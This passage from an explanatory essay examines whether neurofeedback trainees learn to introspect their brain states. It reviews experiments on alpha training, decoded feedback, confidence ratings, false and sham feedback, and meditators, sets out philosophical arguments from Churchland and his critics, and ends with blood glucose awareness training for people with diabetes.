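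As a second check, the researchers swapped the rewarded area on the fourth day for six people, four of whom were in the successful group. If those four had succeeded only because one area was naturally more active, their scores should have reversed. Their average fell to slightly below even, but didn't fully reverse. Nobody's scores improved reliably from day to day. In the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Learning without One's Knowledge*, one of the researchers calls the changes "very mild and transient".

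A later experiment had a clearer result. In *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback* (Ramot, Kimmich and colleagues, 2017), people tried to uncover a hidden picture without knowing that their brain activity was uncovering it. In 15 of the 17 people, connections between brain networks changed in the trained direction.

### Unaware of what?

The participants in these experiments were ignorant of different things. Furnari, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback*, separate people who don't know what they are learning from people who don't know that they are receiving information about their brains at all. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans make a finer division. They ask whether people know that they can influence the feedback, whether they know that it comes from their brain, and whether they have a strategy from the instructions or the setting.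 This gives four kinds of training:

| Kind of training | Knows they can influence the feedback | Knows it comes from the brain | Has a suggested strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active overt cued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Imagining a game of tennis to shift a slow cortical potential |
| Active overt uncued | Yes | Yes | No | Enlarging a disc, in the 2016 experiment by Cortese and colleagues |
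| Active covert | Yes | No | No | Uncovering a picture, in the 2017 experiment by Ramot, Kimmich and colleagues |
| Passive covert | No | No | No | Hearing sounds, in the 2016 experiment by Ramot and colleagues |

The betting experiment belongs in the third row. People knew that their choices affected their winnings, but not that their brain activity did.

Researchers often call decoded neurofeedback "implicit", which suggests that learning happens without conscious effort. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans object that people in the disc experiment had a goal, knew that their brains controlled the result, and were trying hard. Participants may have tested one idea after another, as the dual-process theory of biofeedback describes, and kept the ones that worked. Someone whose strategy was to think about food could know that it made the disc grow, even if "I was thinking about food" is a poor description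 of the brain pattern.

The evidence that people were unaware comes mostly from questions at the end. According to Cortese and colleagues, people in more than 97% of cases in earlier experiments of this type did not know what the training was for. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans think that such answers are weak evidence. By the end of an experiment people may have forgotten a passing thought or sensation, they have little reason to describe everything they noticed, and they may leave out the very thing the researcher wants because it seems irrelevant. (Reports can err in the other direction too, as the person with the rowing movements showed in 1959.)

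The disc experiment illustrates the problem. The researchers explained the two orders of training and asked nine people whether they had trained for high or low confidence first. Five were right and four were wrong, which is consistent with guessing. However, the researchers asked five of the nine people two months after the experiment and the other four after five months. The sample was also very small. Even if each person had a 75% chance of answering correctly, five or fewer out of nine would be right about one time in six.

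### Confidence as a test of awareness

A forced choice on every trial, as in Kamiya's bell procedure, avoids the problem of memory and can pick up knowledge that people wouldn't think to mention. But a good score doesn't show that a person is aware of what they are responding to, and blindsight is the standard example.

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. When an experimenter shows them something there and makes them guess what it is or whether it is present, they do better than chance, while insisting they are only guessing. If discriminating a thing were the same as being aware of it, as some biofeedback researchers assumed, these patients would be aware of what they deny seeing.

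Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans therefore want trainees to rate their confidence in every answer. They propose metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, as a better sign of awareness than accuracy alone. Someone with the profile of a blindsight patient would score above chance, but their confidence would be no higher when they were right. Someone who is aware of the signal but cautious might give low ratings throughout, though still slightly higher ones for right answers. A questionnaire would record both people as "just guessing", while metacognitive sensitivity would distinguish them.

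When Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans proposed this in 2020, they knew of no neurofeedback experiment that had done it. *Online self-evaluation of fMRI-based neurofeedback performance* (2024) describes one. People imagined drawing to bring activity in a movement-related brain area to one of two levels. On each trial, they predicted how well they had done and rated their confidence in the prediction. *Introspection in neurofeedback performance via neurofeedback training of the insula* (2026) reports a related test in which people learned to raise activity in the insula. Their estimates of that activity were weakly associated with the recording. The estimates did not become more accurate over three sessions, and the researchers found no clear evidence of introspection.

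Participants in the betting experiment also rated their confidence on every trial, and in the second session their ratings were higher before good bets than before bad ones. By the standard Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans propose, this difference looks like a trace of awareness. Cortese and colleagues do not interpret it that way, because they hold that people can track their own performance without being aware of what they are tracking. They cite earlier experiments in which people did so while claiming not to have seen the stimuli.

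The ratings don't show which view is right, because people rated their answer about the dots before choosing between A and B. It would be better to ask how sure they are of the bet, or to let them vary their stakes. But even a clear link between stakes and success would not persuade someone who thinks that confidence itself can work unconsciously. The disc experiment gives some support to this view, since it changed people's reports about their own knowledge for a reason they were unaware of.

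### What kind of access this is

The betting experiment shows at most that a brain state can come to influence a person's choice without the person knowing that the state exists. A blindsight patient knows what the question is about and guesses whether a light is there, but the people in the betting experiment made no judgment about their brains. They chose A or B because it seemed the better bet at the time. Since introspection produces judgments about one's own mind, these choices don't count as introspection, even if they often win.

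They also may not have been sensing the brain pattern itself. They could have used anything that correlated with the decoder's two classes and lasted until the bet, such as alertness or the direction their eyes tended to drift. People can use a cue without knowing it, and if they can't describe the cue, they can't help an experimenter rule it out.

Trainees in the alpha experiments could also have learned to score well without noticing anything that the word "A" describes. Saying "A" when a bell rings and hearing whether that was right is much like picking A and seeing whether it wins, so repeated rewards could connect high alpha to the word. The 2019 experiment by Frederick's group doesn't rule this out, because trainees received feedback on every press.

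Changing the rules would help distinguish a learned connection from knowledge that a person can use freely. Suppose an experimenter tells a trained person that A and B have swapped places. Someone who can tell which state they are in will give the opposite answer. If the state only makes A feel like the better choice, the person may still manage by doing the opposite of what they feel. The experimenter should therefore also introduce a new task without feedback, such as squeezing a ball harder in one state than in the other. A person who knows which state they are in can do this at the first attempt, but someone who has learned only that A is sometimes rewarded will not know when to squeeze harder.

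## What trainees say they experience, and how expectation shapes it

People who learned to keep Kamiya's alpha tone on described the experience as calm, relaxed and pleasant, and they seemed to prefer it to low alpha. That calm may be what trainees recognise when they answer "A", but people may also describe calm because they expect alpha to be calming.

### The alpha state

Barbara Brown published a more detailed account of the experience in 1971. As Orne and Wilson describe it, 45 people spent an hour with three coloured lights, one that came on with alpha, one with the faster beta rhythm and one with the slower theta rhythm. Brown encouraged them to play with the lights and look for a feeling that went with each. They then sorted more than 100 mood words into bins of the three colours, or into a white bin if a word matched none. Another 45 people sorted the words without having seen the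 lights. Brown's trainees were more likely than this second group to match words such as "calm", "peaceful" and "dreamlike" to the alpha colour, and words such as "irritated" and "frustrated" to the beta colour.

The colours varied from person to person, so the association of blue with calm doesn't fully explain the result. But the words may describe something other than alpha, since straining to see the lights would lower alpha and could also be frustrating.

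Orne and Wilson's group recruited people for an experiment on conditioning instead of taking volunteers who wanted alpha training. Sixteen men watched a light that was green during alpha and red otherwise, and in the first session they raised their alpha from about two seconds per minute to about eight. Participants rarely mentioned anything like Kamiya's alpha state, and the few who described calm had felt it while the light was on. Participants produced far more alpha while resting in total darkness, but nobody reported an alpha state then.

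The calm therefore can't depend only on how much alpha a person has. Orne and Wilson thought it might come from raising alpha in conditions that normally lower it, such as light. But people raise alpha in the light largely by not looking directly at anything, so trainees who reported calm may have been describing how that feels.

People can have high alpha while they are afraid. In 1974 Orne and David Paskewitz told ten people that they might get electric shocks to the leg whenever a warning tone was on, and that producing alpha would turn the tone off. Their heart rates rose by more than ten beats a minute, and they said afterwards that they had been anxious, but their alpha stayed near its resting level apart from slight dips early on. Twelve other people had declined to come back for the shocks, so the ten may have been unusually tolerant of fear.

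People also differ in how their alpha responds to the same activity. When Orne's group had 11 people count backwards in the dark, alpha rose in seven and fell in four. These two groups differed in the same way during a much harder subtraction task. High alpha probably doesn't feel the same to everyone. Discrimination training could still work, because each trainee needs only a sign that is reliable for them.

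### Suggestion and success

Travis, Kondo and Knott (1975), in *Subjective aspects of alpha enhancement*, collected reports from 140 people in four experiments. According to Orne and Wilson, only about 60% of them found it neutral or pleasant to try to raise their alpha. Walsh had shown a year earlier that people's expectations and their sense of what the experimenter wanted affected whether they reported a good experience.

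Plotkin's *Long-term Eyes-closed Alpha-enhancement Training* (1978) tested whether the setting contributed too. Twelve people had ten sessions of nearly an hour each with their eyes closed, half under stronger sensory deprivation than the rest. The training did not raise alpha significantly above its best resting level. Plotkin attributed the unusual experiences people reported partly to sensory deprivation, partly to suggestion and partly to the experience of success. Success could contribute because people who hear that they are doing well may feel good whatever the tone measures. Twelve people are too few to show how much each influence contributed.

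Beliefs can affect answers on discrimination tests as well as descriptions of experience. When Orne's group tried to repeat Kamiya's bell experiment with automatic prompts, people said "alpha" more and more often, both when it was present and when it was absent. This looked like learning at first because they recognised alpha more often, but d′ was very low. They apparently believed that their alpha was increasing from day to day. It was, but knowing this didn't help them tell whether alpha was present at a given moment.

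### Trying, sensing and having no strategy

Researchers have more recently compared what successful and unsuccessful trainees say. Kober, Witte and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to modulate one's own brain activity*, gave 20 people ten training sessions and asked them after the first and last sessions what mental strategy they had used. Ten people tried to raise the sensorimotor rhythm, which has 12 to 15 cycles a second and appears when someone is still but attentive. The other ten tried to raise gamma, a much faster rhythm.

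After the first session, every trainee named a strategy, such as picturing colours, relaxing or cheering on the feedback bar. After the last session, four people in the sensorimotor group no longer named one. Their sensorimotor rhythm had grown stronger over the sessions in all four cases, while the six who still named a strategy had not improved as a group. The gamma group did not improve either, and the one member who no longer named a strategy got slightly worse.

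Kober and colleagues suggest that for the four successful people the skill had become automatic, as dual-process theory predicts. If so, a skilled trainee might have little to say about how they do it. But the four had begun with a rhythm about one standard deviation stronger than that of the other six, although the difference was not significant in so small a group. Perhaps they found the task easy from the start and never needed a strategy.

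"No strategy" is also an ambiguous answer. Davelaar, Barnby and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Subjective Experiences in Learners and Non-learners in Frontal Alpha Neurofeedback*, point out that it could mean doing nothing or doing many different things, just as "relaxation" could mean feeling relaxed or trying to relax. To get fuller answers, they interviewed 16 people for about ten minutes each, straight after a five-minute session of trying to raise alpha at the front of the head. The interviewer took each person back through the session moment by moment and repeated their words to check the interviewer's understanding.

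Alpha rose in four people, whom the researchers call learners. Learners averaged 0.5 mentions each of trying to do something, compared with 2 for the 12 non-learners. Learners more often mentioned being aware of something, such as the beeps or another person in the room (1.5 mentions each, compared with 0.6). The researchers suggest that people do better when they sense more and try less.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference in trying was significant (p = 0.014), but the researchers compared eight topics, and chance would produce at least one difference that large about 11% of the time. Nobody received sham feedback, so the four learners' alpha may simply have drifted upwards, perhaps because they had stopped trying and let their minds wander. The learners mostly described sensing sounds, their surroundings and their own moods, and did not describe a sensation that came and went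 with alpha.

### Meditators and a live graph

People who have practised observing their own minds might give better descriptions. Garrison, Santoyo and colleagues (2013), in *Effortless awareness*, studied ten meditators with an average of more than 10,000 hours of practice. The feedback came from the posterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that is active when people think about themselves. In each run, the meditators spent 30 seconds judging whether adjectives described them, which provided a baseline, and then did one minute of the main task. There were 16 runs in four steps:

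1. In four runs, they attended to their breath and saw a graph of their brain activity afterwards.
2. In three runs, they meditated on an arbitrary graph and again saw their own afterwards.
3. In three runs, they meditated on a live graph of their own activity, which was red above the baseline and blue below it.
4. In six runs, they tried to turn the graph blue and then red.

After every run, they described their experience and said how well the graph matched it. One researcher then sorted the descriptions. Those that went with low activity included 99 mentions of concentration and 48 of making no effort. Those that went with high activity included 64 mentions of distraction and 19 of effort. One meditator said the graph turned bluer the more they relaxed and stopped trying to do anything.

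Some reports did not fit what scientists already believed about the region. Several meditators' minds wandered without the graph turning red. One was surprised to see blue while thinking about the rest of the day, so this meditator was not just reporting what they had expected to see. Garrison and colleagues suggest that activity rises when people get caught up in their thoughts, not when they merely have them. They came up with this distinction after seeing the graphs, so they would need new recordings to test it.

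The counts don't measure how often experience and brain activity agreed, because the researcher who sorted the descriptions could see the graphs and assigned a passage to high or low activity only if both the description and the graph indicated that level. The meditators also answered questions about distraction and effort after each run, which may have suggested those words to them.

Seeing the graph could also change what people remembered. One meditator recalled getting lost at a certain point, but began to doubt when it had happened after looking at the graph. *What about the “Self” is Processed in the Posterior Cingulate Cortex?* (2013) describes a meditator who tried to turn the graph red by thinking about wedding plans, but saw it turn blue. The meditator then thought about babies, linked this to a small red blip, and wondered whether concentrating on the task was keeping the graph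 blue. These explanations may be right, but explaining either colour after seeing it does not show that the meditator could have predicted it.

The meditators could lower the activity on request, which is better evidence that they had learned something. But this tested only whether they could control the activity, and they could still see the graph. The systematic review *Meditation and neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that neurofeedback may track effortless awareness in experienced meditators, but that the evidence is preliminary because samples are small and few studies have good control conditions.

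### False feedback about a recent choice

Researchers can test how much feedback shapes a report by giving people false feedback. In choice blindness experiments, a person picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then presents the other face as the one they picked. Many people miss the switch and explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this kind of sincere but false explanation a confabulation.

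In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) adapted this method to a choice that nobody else could see. Thirty people looked at a face and a spiral, half transparent and overlaid, and chose which to attend to for five seconds. The two images took turns becoming clearer, a little under twice a second. Attending to one image makes the EEG follow its rhythm more closely. A decoder trained on trials in which the researchers told people where to attend could therefore infer the choice by checking which image's rhythm matched the recording better.

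A picture of a face or a spiral then appeared for half a second as feedback. It matched the decoder's reading on 75% of the trials and showed the other image on the rest. Participants knew that the feedback was sometimes false, but not when. On 120 trials with each kind of feedback, they reported which image they had chosen and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers counted a report as correct if it agreed with the decoder.

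| Reports | Correct after true feedback | Correct after false feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% |
| High confidence (3 or 4) | 80% | 46% |
| Low confidence (1 or 2) | 58% | 66% |

Sixteen of the participants also did trials without feedback. On these trials they were less accurate than after true feedback but more accurate than after false feedback, so feedback could both help and mislead them.

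After false feedback, 43% of reports were wrong. People gave a high confidence rating to about 58% of their wrong reports but only 39% of their correct ones, whereas people are normally more confident when they are correct.

The more clearly the EEG favoured one image, the more accurate people's reports were, whether the feedback was true or false, so they were not simply repeating the feedback. Confident false reports came mostly from trials on which the EEG evidence was weak or variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence about their choice with outside cues, and rely more on whichever is more dependable. Someone whose attention has drifted between the two images has little internal evidence, so the feedback can determine both what they report and how sure they feel.

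The main weakness is the decoder, which was right only 78% of the time when the researchers knew where people were attending. When it misread a choice, the supposedly false feedback showed the image the person had really chosen, and an honest report counted as a confabulation. If the decoder was equally accurate in the main experiment and made its errors at random, the overall scores imply that people reported their real choice about 82% of the time when the feedback agreed with it and 68% when it did not. False feedback would still have misled them, but about 18 of the 43 percentage points of "wrong" reports would have been honest reports of choices the decoder had misread.

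Such errors could also explain much of the reversal in confidence, because people have good reason to feel surer when the screen shows their real choice than when it shows the other image. In practice trials, however, the researchers found that the decoder was no more likely to be wrong when the EEG evidence was weak. If that is right, decoder errors can't explain why confident false reports came mostly from trials with weak evidence. The finding is surprising, though, because a decoder normally makes more mistakes when two options match the recording almost equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback changes what people report, but weaker evidence that they are surer of their false reports than of their true ones.

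### Feeling in control with sham feedback

Alpha trainees may be even easier to mislead, because they have no remembered choice to compare with the feedback. *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation* (Maaz, Dia and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of 30 people who tried to enlarge a circle with their thoughts. In one group, the circle grew when alpha fell. The other two groups came from *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*. The genuine group saw the circle grow when their own alpha rose, while the sham group saw it follow an earlier recording.

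Alpha rose in the new group as it had in the other two, even though this made the circle smaller. All three groups, including the people whose brains had no effect on the circle, gave similar ratings of how much control they had felt and how likely they thought it was that the feedback was random. But nobody had learned to control alpha, so there was no real control for anyone to feel.

A longer trial avoids this problem because its training worked. In *Alpha activity neuromodulation induced by individual alpha-based neurofeedback learning in ecological context* (2021), 48 people trained over 12 weeks with a wearable EEG device. Twenty-five heard feedback based on their own alpha, and the other 23 heard the feedback of someone in the first group. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. Alpha increased across sessions only in the group with real feedback,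 but both groups came to feel more in control, more relaxed and less anxious, with no significant difference between them. The trial may have been too small to detect a small difference, but most of the change in how people felt evidently did not depend on their alpha.

According to Maaz and colleagues, well-controlled studies have traced clinical and behavioural improvements after neurofeedback to factors such as expectation, motivation and the impression that brain technology makes on people. Trainees may therefore really feel calmer after training but wrongly attribute this to raising their alpha activity.

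Real feedback can affect alpha without people feeling more relaxed. Biswas and Ray (2019), in *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect*, gave each of 24 people a mixture of real feedback, a constant tone and, without telling them, feedback replayed from an earlier trial. Alpha was significantly higher with real than with replayed feedback in 11 people, or six after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the people whose alpha increased most did not report being more relaxed than the others. They rated their relaxation only once, after about an hour and a half, so the ratings can't show whether a person felt calmer when their alpha was high.

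## Is the trained skill introspection? The arguments

Sceptics can argue that success in discrimination training doesn't show that a trainee has learned to introspect, even if the trainee says "A" at the right moments and describes a feeling of calm. The experimenter rewards only answers that agree with a recording, and many things besides introspection can make answers agree with it.

The claim about reward is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because rewarding a correct answer doesn't determine how the learner reaches it. A music teacher also marks a pupil's answers right or wrong against the notes on the page, and some pupils learn to hear the difference between a major and a minor chord.

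The claim about cues is also true, but cues help more in some experiments than in others, and researchers can sometimes measure how much. In the successful runs of Frederick's 2012 experiment, people scored 19 percentage points above chance, and even using the timing of the prompts perfectly would have gained them only about three of those points. Mental effort and tension around the eyes are harder to measure, so they remain a problem.

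The argument shows only that a good score isn't enough to establish introspection. Some trainees may still be introspecting, and a trainee can introspect and read cues at the same time. Someone who answers "A" because they notice that their inner speech has stopped is introspecting the silence and using it to infer that alpha is present.

### When the target is not mental

Another argument would apply even to a trainee with a perfect score and no outside cues:

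1. Introspection produces judgments about mental states.
2. A heartbeat, a burst of alpha and a slow cortical potential are not mental states.
3. So nobody can introspect them, however accurately they detect them.

Few philosophers would deny the first premise, and Kamiya avoided it only by redefining introspection. The second premise is also hard to deny for the heart, but it is less obvious for the brain, because many materialists think that mental states are brain states. Even if they are right, some things that a machine can measure in a brain are not mental states. Blood flow isn't one, and alpha looks like a poor candidate too. Orne and Paskewitz's participants were afraid of electric shocks while their alpha stayed near its resting level, so roughly the same amount of alpha can accompany both fear and calm.

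Some targets are harder to dismiss as having nothing to do with the mind. In the 2016 disc experiment, Cortese and colleagues built their decoder from people's ratings of their own confidence, so the pattern it targeted was closely tied to a mental state. If people learned to tell when that pattern was present, a critic could still ask what cues they used.

Even when the target is not a mental state, a trainee may infer that alpha is high from an introspective judgment such as "my mind has gone quiet".

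### Churchland's trained introspectors

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks people could introspect brain states directly if they learned enough neuroscience. He argued for this in a 1979 book and again in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), where he credits Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty with exploring the idea first.

Churchland starts from how a new scientific theory absorbs an old one. The new theory must contain laws, in its own vocabulary, that closely match the old ones. If the match is good enough, we conclude that the two theories describe the same things. That is how physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and the sound of middle A with air pressure oscillating 440 times a second. Churchland thinks neuroscience might absorb our everyday talk of pains and beliefs in the same way.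 He calls this an empirical question, and he has argued elsewhere that everyday psychology may be too poor a theory to survive.

Churchland then argues that people can learn to perceive things in the new theory's terms. A child who hears a symphony as a single mass of sound may, forty years later as the orchestra's conductor, hear separate chords and the melody they support. A wine taster who knows some chemistry can distinguish fifteen or twenty elements in red wine, such as tannin and fructose, and estimate how much of each is present. He thinks we already learn most of our introspective distinctions in this way, slowly and guided by the psychological words of our language. With better concepts and enough practice, we might come to notice dopamine levels or the firing rates of particular nerve pathways.

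Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, sets out the theory of perception behind this claim. Churchland separates two senses in which a sensation can be "of" something:

- In the objective sense, a sensation is of heat if, under normal conditions, the person has sensations of that kind only when something around them really is hot.
- In the subjective sense, it is of heat if the person normally responds to it, without inference, by judging that something is hot.

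Education can change how a person responds to a sensation. Someone who sees steam and works out that the coffee must be hot is making an inference. If they learn to judge the coffee hot automatically when they see steam, then on Churchland's view they see the heat.

On this account, introspection uses the information a sensation carries about itself. Mandik compares it to relabelling a thermometer. The height of the mercury indicates the room's temperature, but if we replace the degrees on the scale with millimetres, the same column indicates its own height. The new scale can be wrong, showing 3 millimetres when the true height is 3.5, so Churchland doesn't expect introspection to be infallible.

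Alpha training is a rough test of whether people can do this with one feature of the brain, and the results so far are not encouraging for Churchland. In the objective sense, a feeling is of high alpha only if it normally occurs when alpha is high. By their tenth session, Frederick's 40 successful trainees in the 2012 study were right just under 57% of the time. Some of their answers were surely guesses, so the feeling behind the others may have been more reliable. If Kamiya's six trainees really reached nearly 100%, they came much closer to meeting the definition.

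Churchland could fairly reply that none of these people had learned the mature neuroscience he had in mind. Frederick's trainees read only a few lines about what high and low alpha tend to feel like. The comparison with the conductor also depends on the information being there to find. The ear separates high frequencies from low ones before anyone learns the names of the notes, but the brain has no receptors for its own rhythms. Only experiments can show whether alpha affects the processes that produce a judgment.

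### Would they only relabel what they already feel?

Critics object that Churchland's trained introspectors would just have new names for old experiences. He thinks, for example, that a person could learn to recognise pins and needles as a shortage of oxygen in the nerve endings. A critic would say that this person notices the same tingling as before and has learned its cause from a book.

Churchland's best reply is that the new concepts let people make finer distinctions. Everyday language has one word, "pain", for sensations that arise from different types of nerve fibre. A person who learns to sort those sensations by fibre type gains an ability that someone with only the word "pain" lacks. The training has done more than relabel the sensations if the learner couldn't tell them apart at all beforehand. But before training, the child at the symphony may well have heard that two chords were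 different without being able to name either.

The same doubt applies to alpha trainees. They start at chance, perhaps because they notice nothing relevant, or perhaps because they notice moments of calm but don't yet know whether calm means "A" or "B". To find out, an experimenter could ring a bell twice and ask untrained people whether they felt the same both times. If their answers already matched changes in alpha, the later training would only have taught them which letter to use for each state.

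Sydney Shoemaker raised a different objection in *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985). He accepts that people might learn to report dopamine levels in a "quasi-introspective way", and that this could improve their understanding of their own emotions. But he questions whether their awareness of the dopamine would itself be genuine introspective awareness, though it would in some sense involve such awareness. Someone who instantly judges that the coffee is hot still relies on having seen the steam, and a critic of Churchland can say that practice has only made the inference faster. On this view, a trainee who feels calm and instantly answers "A" is introspecting the calm and inferring the alpha from it.

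Some philosophers object that we can't introspect any features of our experiences themselves. If you look at a blue square and try to attend to your experience of it, they argue, you find only the blueness and squareness of the thing in front of you. On this view, called transparency, nobody could notice alpha as a property of their own experience. A trainee could at most notice that the room seemed further away or that their chest felt loose.

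Mandik replies that it would be odd if we could relabel a thermometer but never our own sensations. He thinks transparency seems obvious because children learn to call objects blue long before they learn that sensations of blue exist, and the habit persists. This is a good reason to think that introspecting a brain state may be possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

*Introspecting brain* rejects Churchland's proposal more broadly, partly because the proposal treats introspection as a kind of perception. Philosophers who think we detect our own states and those who think we work them out also disagree mainly about whether introspection is anything like perception.

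### If everyone reads cues

The distinction between introspection and cue-reading matters less if ordinary self-knowledge also comes from reading cues. Gilbert Ryle emphasised in 1949 how much people learn about their own minds from their outward behaviour. The psychologist Daryl Bem came closest to saying that people learn about themselves just as they learn about others. For example, someone who keeps driving across town to get Thai food might conclude from this that they like it.

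The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best-known experiments behind this view, by Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues. The researchers asked shoppers why they had chosen one pair of stockings over others. The stockings' position on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers didn't know this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another experiment, hearing that a job applicant had spilled coffee at the interview affected people's ratings of the applicant's flexibility without their realising it. In such cases, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers, so Nisbett and his colleagues concluded that both came from the same common-sense theories about why people do things.

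Alison Gopnik drew a similar conclusion from research showing that children learn to report their own past false beliefs at about the same age as they learn to attribute false beliefs to others. She thinks adults feel that they know their own beliefs directly because they are so practised at theorising about them that they no longer notice doing it, much as a strong chess player seems to just see that a move is good. Churchland agrees that practice makes a judgment feel immediate, but takes the practised judgment to be perception.

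If these views applied to everything in the mind, a trainee who read cues would be doing what everyone does. But neither the trainee nor anyone else would be introspecting if we knew our own minds in exactly the way we know other people's, because introspection has to be a method that works only on oneself.

None of these writers goes that far. Ryle allowed for twinges, tickles and silent soliloquies that an observer can't detect. Nisbett and Wilson thought people know their current sensations with near certainty and lack access only to the causes of what they do. Peter Carruthers, who defended the interpretive view more recently, applies it to beliefs and desires but accepts that we can introspect inner speech and visual imagery.

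These exceptions cover most of what trainees in feedback experiments have to go on. Carruthers, Nisbett or Ryle would accept that a person has a special way of knowing about a mental picture, a pause in inner speech or a thump in the chest. But trainees who say that they raised their alpha by relaxing are explaining the cause of a result, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect them to give the explanation that anyone else would guess. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, notes that Ericsson and Simon tried to identify when such reports are reliable by modelling how people produce them.

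Philosophers who believe in an inner sense answer the interpretive view by pointing to cases with no behaviour to interpret. John Locke thought that we perceive the operations of our own minds with something like a sense, and his modern successors describe a process in which a mental state causes a judgment about itself. Someone who sits still and silent in the dark, as Kamiya's trainees did, can usually say whether they are picturing a face. Gopnik accepts that people in this position have some direct evidence about themselves, though she thinks they easily override it.

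Other philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, believe that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. When you attend to a pain, they hold, you are aware of it directly because the pain itself is part of your awareness. They can also argue that you must know at least some of your experiences without interpreting anything, because if you knew every cue only by interpreting another cue, you could never start.

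The two views differ on what training could do. An inner sense is a causal process that can make mistakes, and practice might improve it or even extend it to states it didn't detect before. Acquaintance is limited to what a person is already experiencing, so feedback could draw a trainee's attention to a faint calm and teach them what to call it, but it couldn't acquaint them with a voltage. Scores in discrimination training can't show which view is right, because on either view a trainee could notice calm and correctly answer "A".

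Most supporters and opponents of inner sense agree that introspection doesn't seem to have an appearance of its own, the way seeing red does. So a successful trainee who can't describe any special sensation of detecting alpha may still be introspecting.

### Four trainees and the six conditions

Four trainees can all get the right answer but differ in which of the six conditions from the beginning they meet. One uses the timing of the prompts. Another feels a thump in the chest and says that their heart has just beaten. A third says that alpha is low because they have been trying to picture a face. The fourth simply finds "A" coming to mind.

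| Condition | Prompt timing | Thump in the chest | Own effort | Answer comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a mental state | No | No, but "I feel a thump" is | No, but "I am trying to picture a face" is | Unclear |
| Works only on oneself | No | Yes | Usually | Depends on the source |
| About the present or just before | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct | No | Yes, for the thump | Yes for the effort, no for alpha | Seems so |
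| Detects an existing state | Only through the software | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the source |
| Takes special reflection | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |

The trainee who uses timing is the easiest to judge. They are not introspecting, because anyone with a stopwatch and a list of the previous correct answers could respond for them. The software waits for their alpha to reach the right level before it prompts them, so their answer does depend indirectly on their alpha. An answer can therefore depend causally on the state it describes without being introspective.

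The person who feels the thump makes two judgments, "I feel a thump" and "my heart just beat," and only the first is introspective. Churchland's theory also implies this, because the second judgment uses the sensation as information about the heart rather than about the sensation itself. A better score on a heartbeat test therefore doesn't necessarily mean better introspection.

The person who reports effort is harder to classify. People usually know what they are trying to do because they have decided to do it, and philosophers who require detection may not count this as introspection. But deciding to picture a face doesn't guarantee that one appears, and if the trainee waits until they notice one, they have detected something in their own mind. The rule that only the trainee can know about the effort also has an exception. If the screen shows which way to shift brain activity, everyone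 in the room knows what the trainee is trying to do.

A trainee who just finds the answer coming to mind can't tell where it came from, though they may look most like an introspector because they aren't aware of any inference. The answer might come from a faint sensation or from the length of the wait since the last prompt, and if Gopnik is right about experts, the two could feel equally immediate. And if by "A" the trainee means only "the answer that will turn out to be correct", they have made no judgment about their mind, much like the people in the betting experiment who felt that one option was the better bet.

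But suppose the target were confidence instead of alpha, "A" meant "I feel confident", and the feeling caused the answer. Then an answer that simply came to mind would meet every condition for introspection except perhaps special reflection, which many philosophers don't require.

### Teaching the cues openly

Researchers on alpha usually treat cues as a nuisance, but instructors in diabetes care teach them deliberately. People with type 1 diabetes have to inject insulin, and too much for their food and activity can push their blood glucose dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Early symptoms such as trembling or trouble concentrating usually warn them to eat. According to *Psychoeducation for adults with type 1 diabetes and problematic hypoglycemia* (2026), 25% to 40% of adults with the disease have weak or late warning symptoms, even among users of the latest technology. *Cost-effectiveness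 of a Novel Hypoglycaemia Programme* adds that glucose sensors and other devices prevent many severe episodes but don't consistently restore people's own awareness.

Feedback alone doesn't seem to help much. In *Accuracy of subjective blood glucose estimation by patients with insulin-dependent diabetes*, Moses and Bradley (1985) had 20 patients estimate their glucose and encouraged them to use their mood as a guide. Some learned the true value immediately and others later, but neither group's estimates improved significantly. Each person's mood followed glucose consistently, but the pattern differed considerably between people, so general advice about moods would not have helped.

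Daniel Cox and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed a fuller programme, blood glucose awareness training. In the version that Schachinger, Hegar and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial of Blood Glucose Awareness Training*, tested, groups of five to twelve people meet for about two hours a week:

| Week | Topic |
|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction |
| 2 | Physical symptoms |
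| 3 | Changes in thinking and coordination |
| 4 | Changes in mood |
| 5 | Recent insulin injections |
| 6 | Food |
| 7 | Exercise |
| 8 | Review and keeping up the skill |

Weeks 2 to 4 cover what the programme's designers call internal cues, and weeks 5 to 7 cover external ones. Between meetings, people use a diary to record their symptoms, their recent food, insulin and exercise, and an estimate of their glucose, which they then measure. They plot each estimate against the measurement to see what kinds of mistakes they make. This is much like Kamiya's procedure, except that a blood test replaces the electrode trace and the instructors tell people what to look for.

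Cox, Gonder-Frederick and colleagues (1991), in *Intensive versus standard blood glucose awareness training (BGAT) with insulin-dependent diabetes*, randomly assigned 39 patients to standard training, a more intensive version or a control group. Both kinds of training made patients' estimates of their blood glucose more accurate. Their general knowledge of diabetes and the number of times they measured their glucose did not change, so neither explains the improvement.

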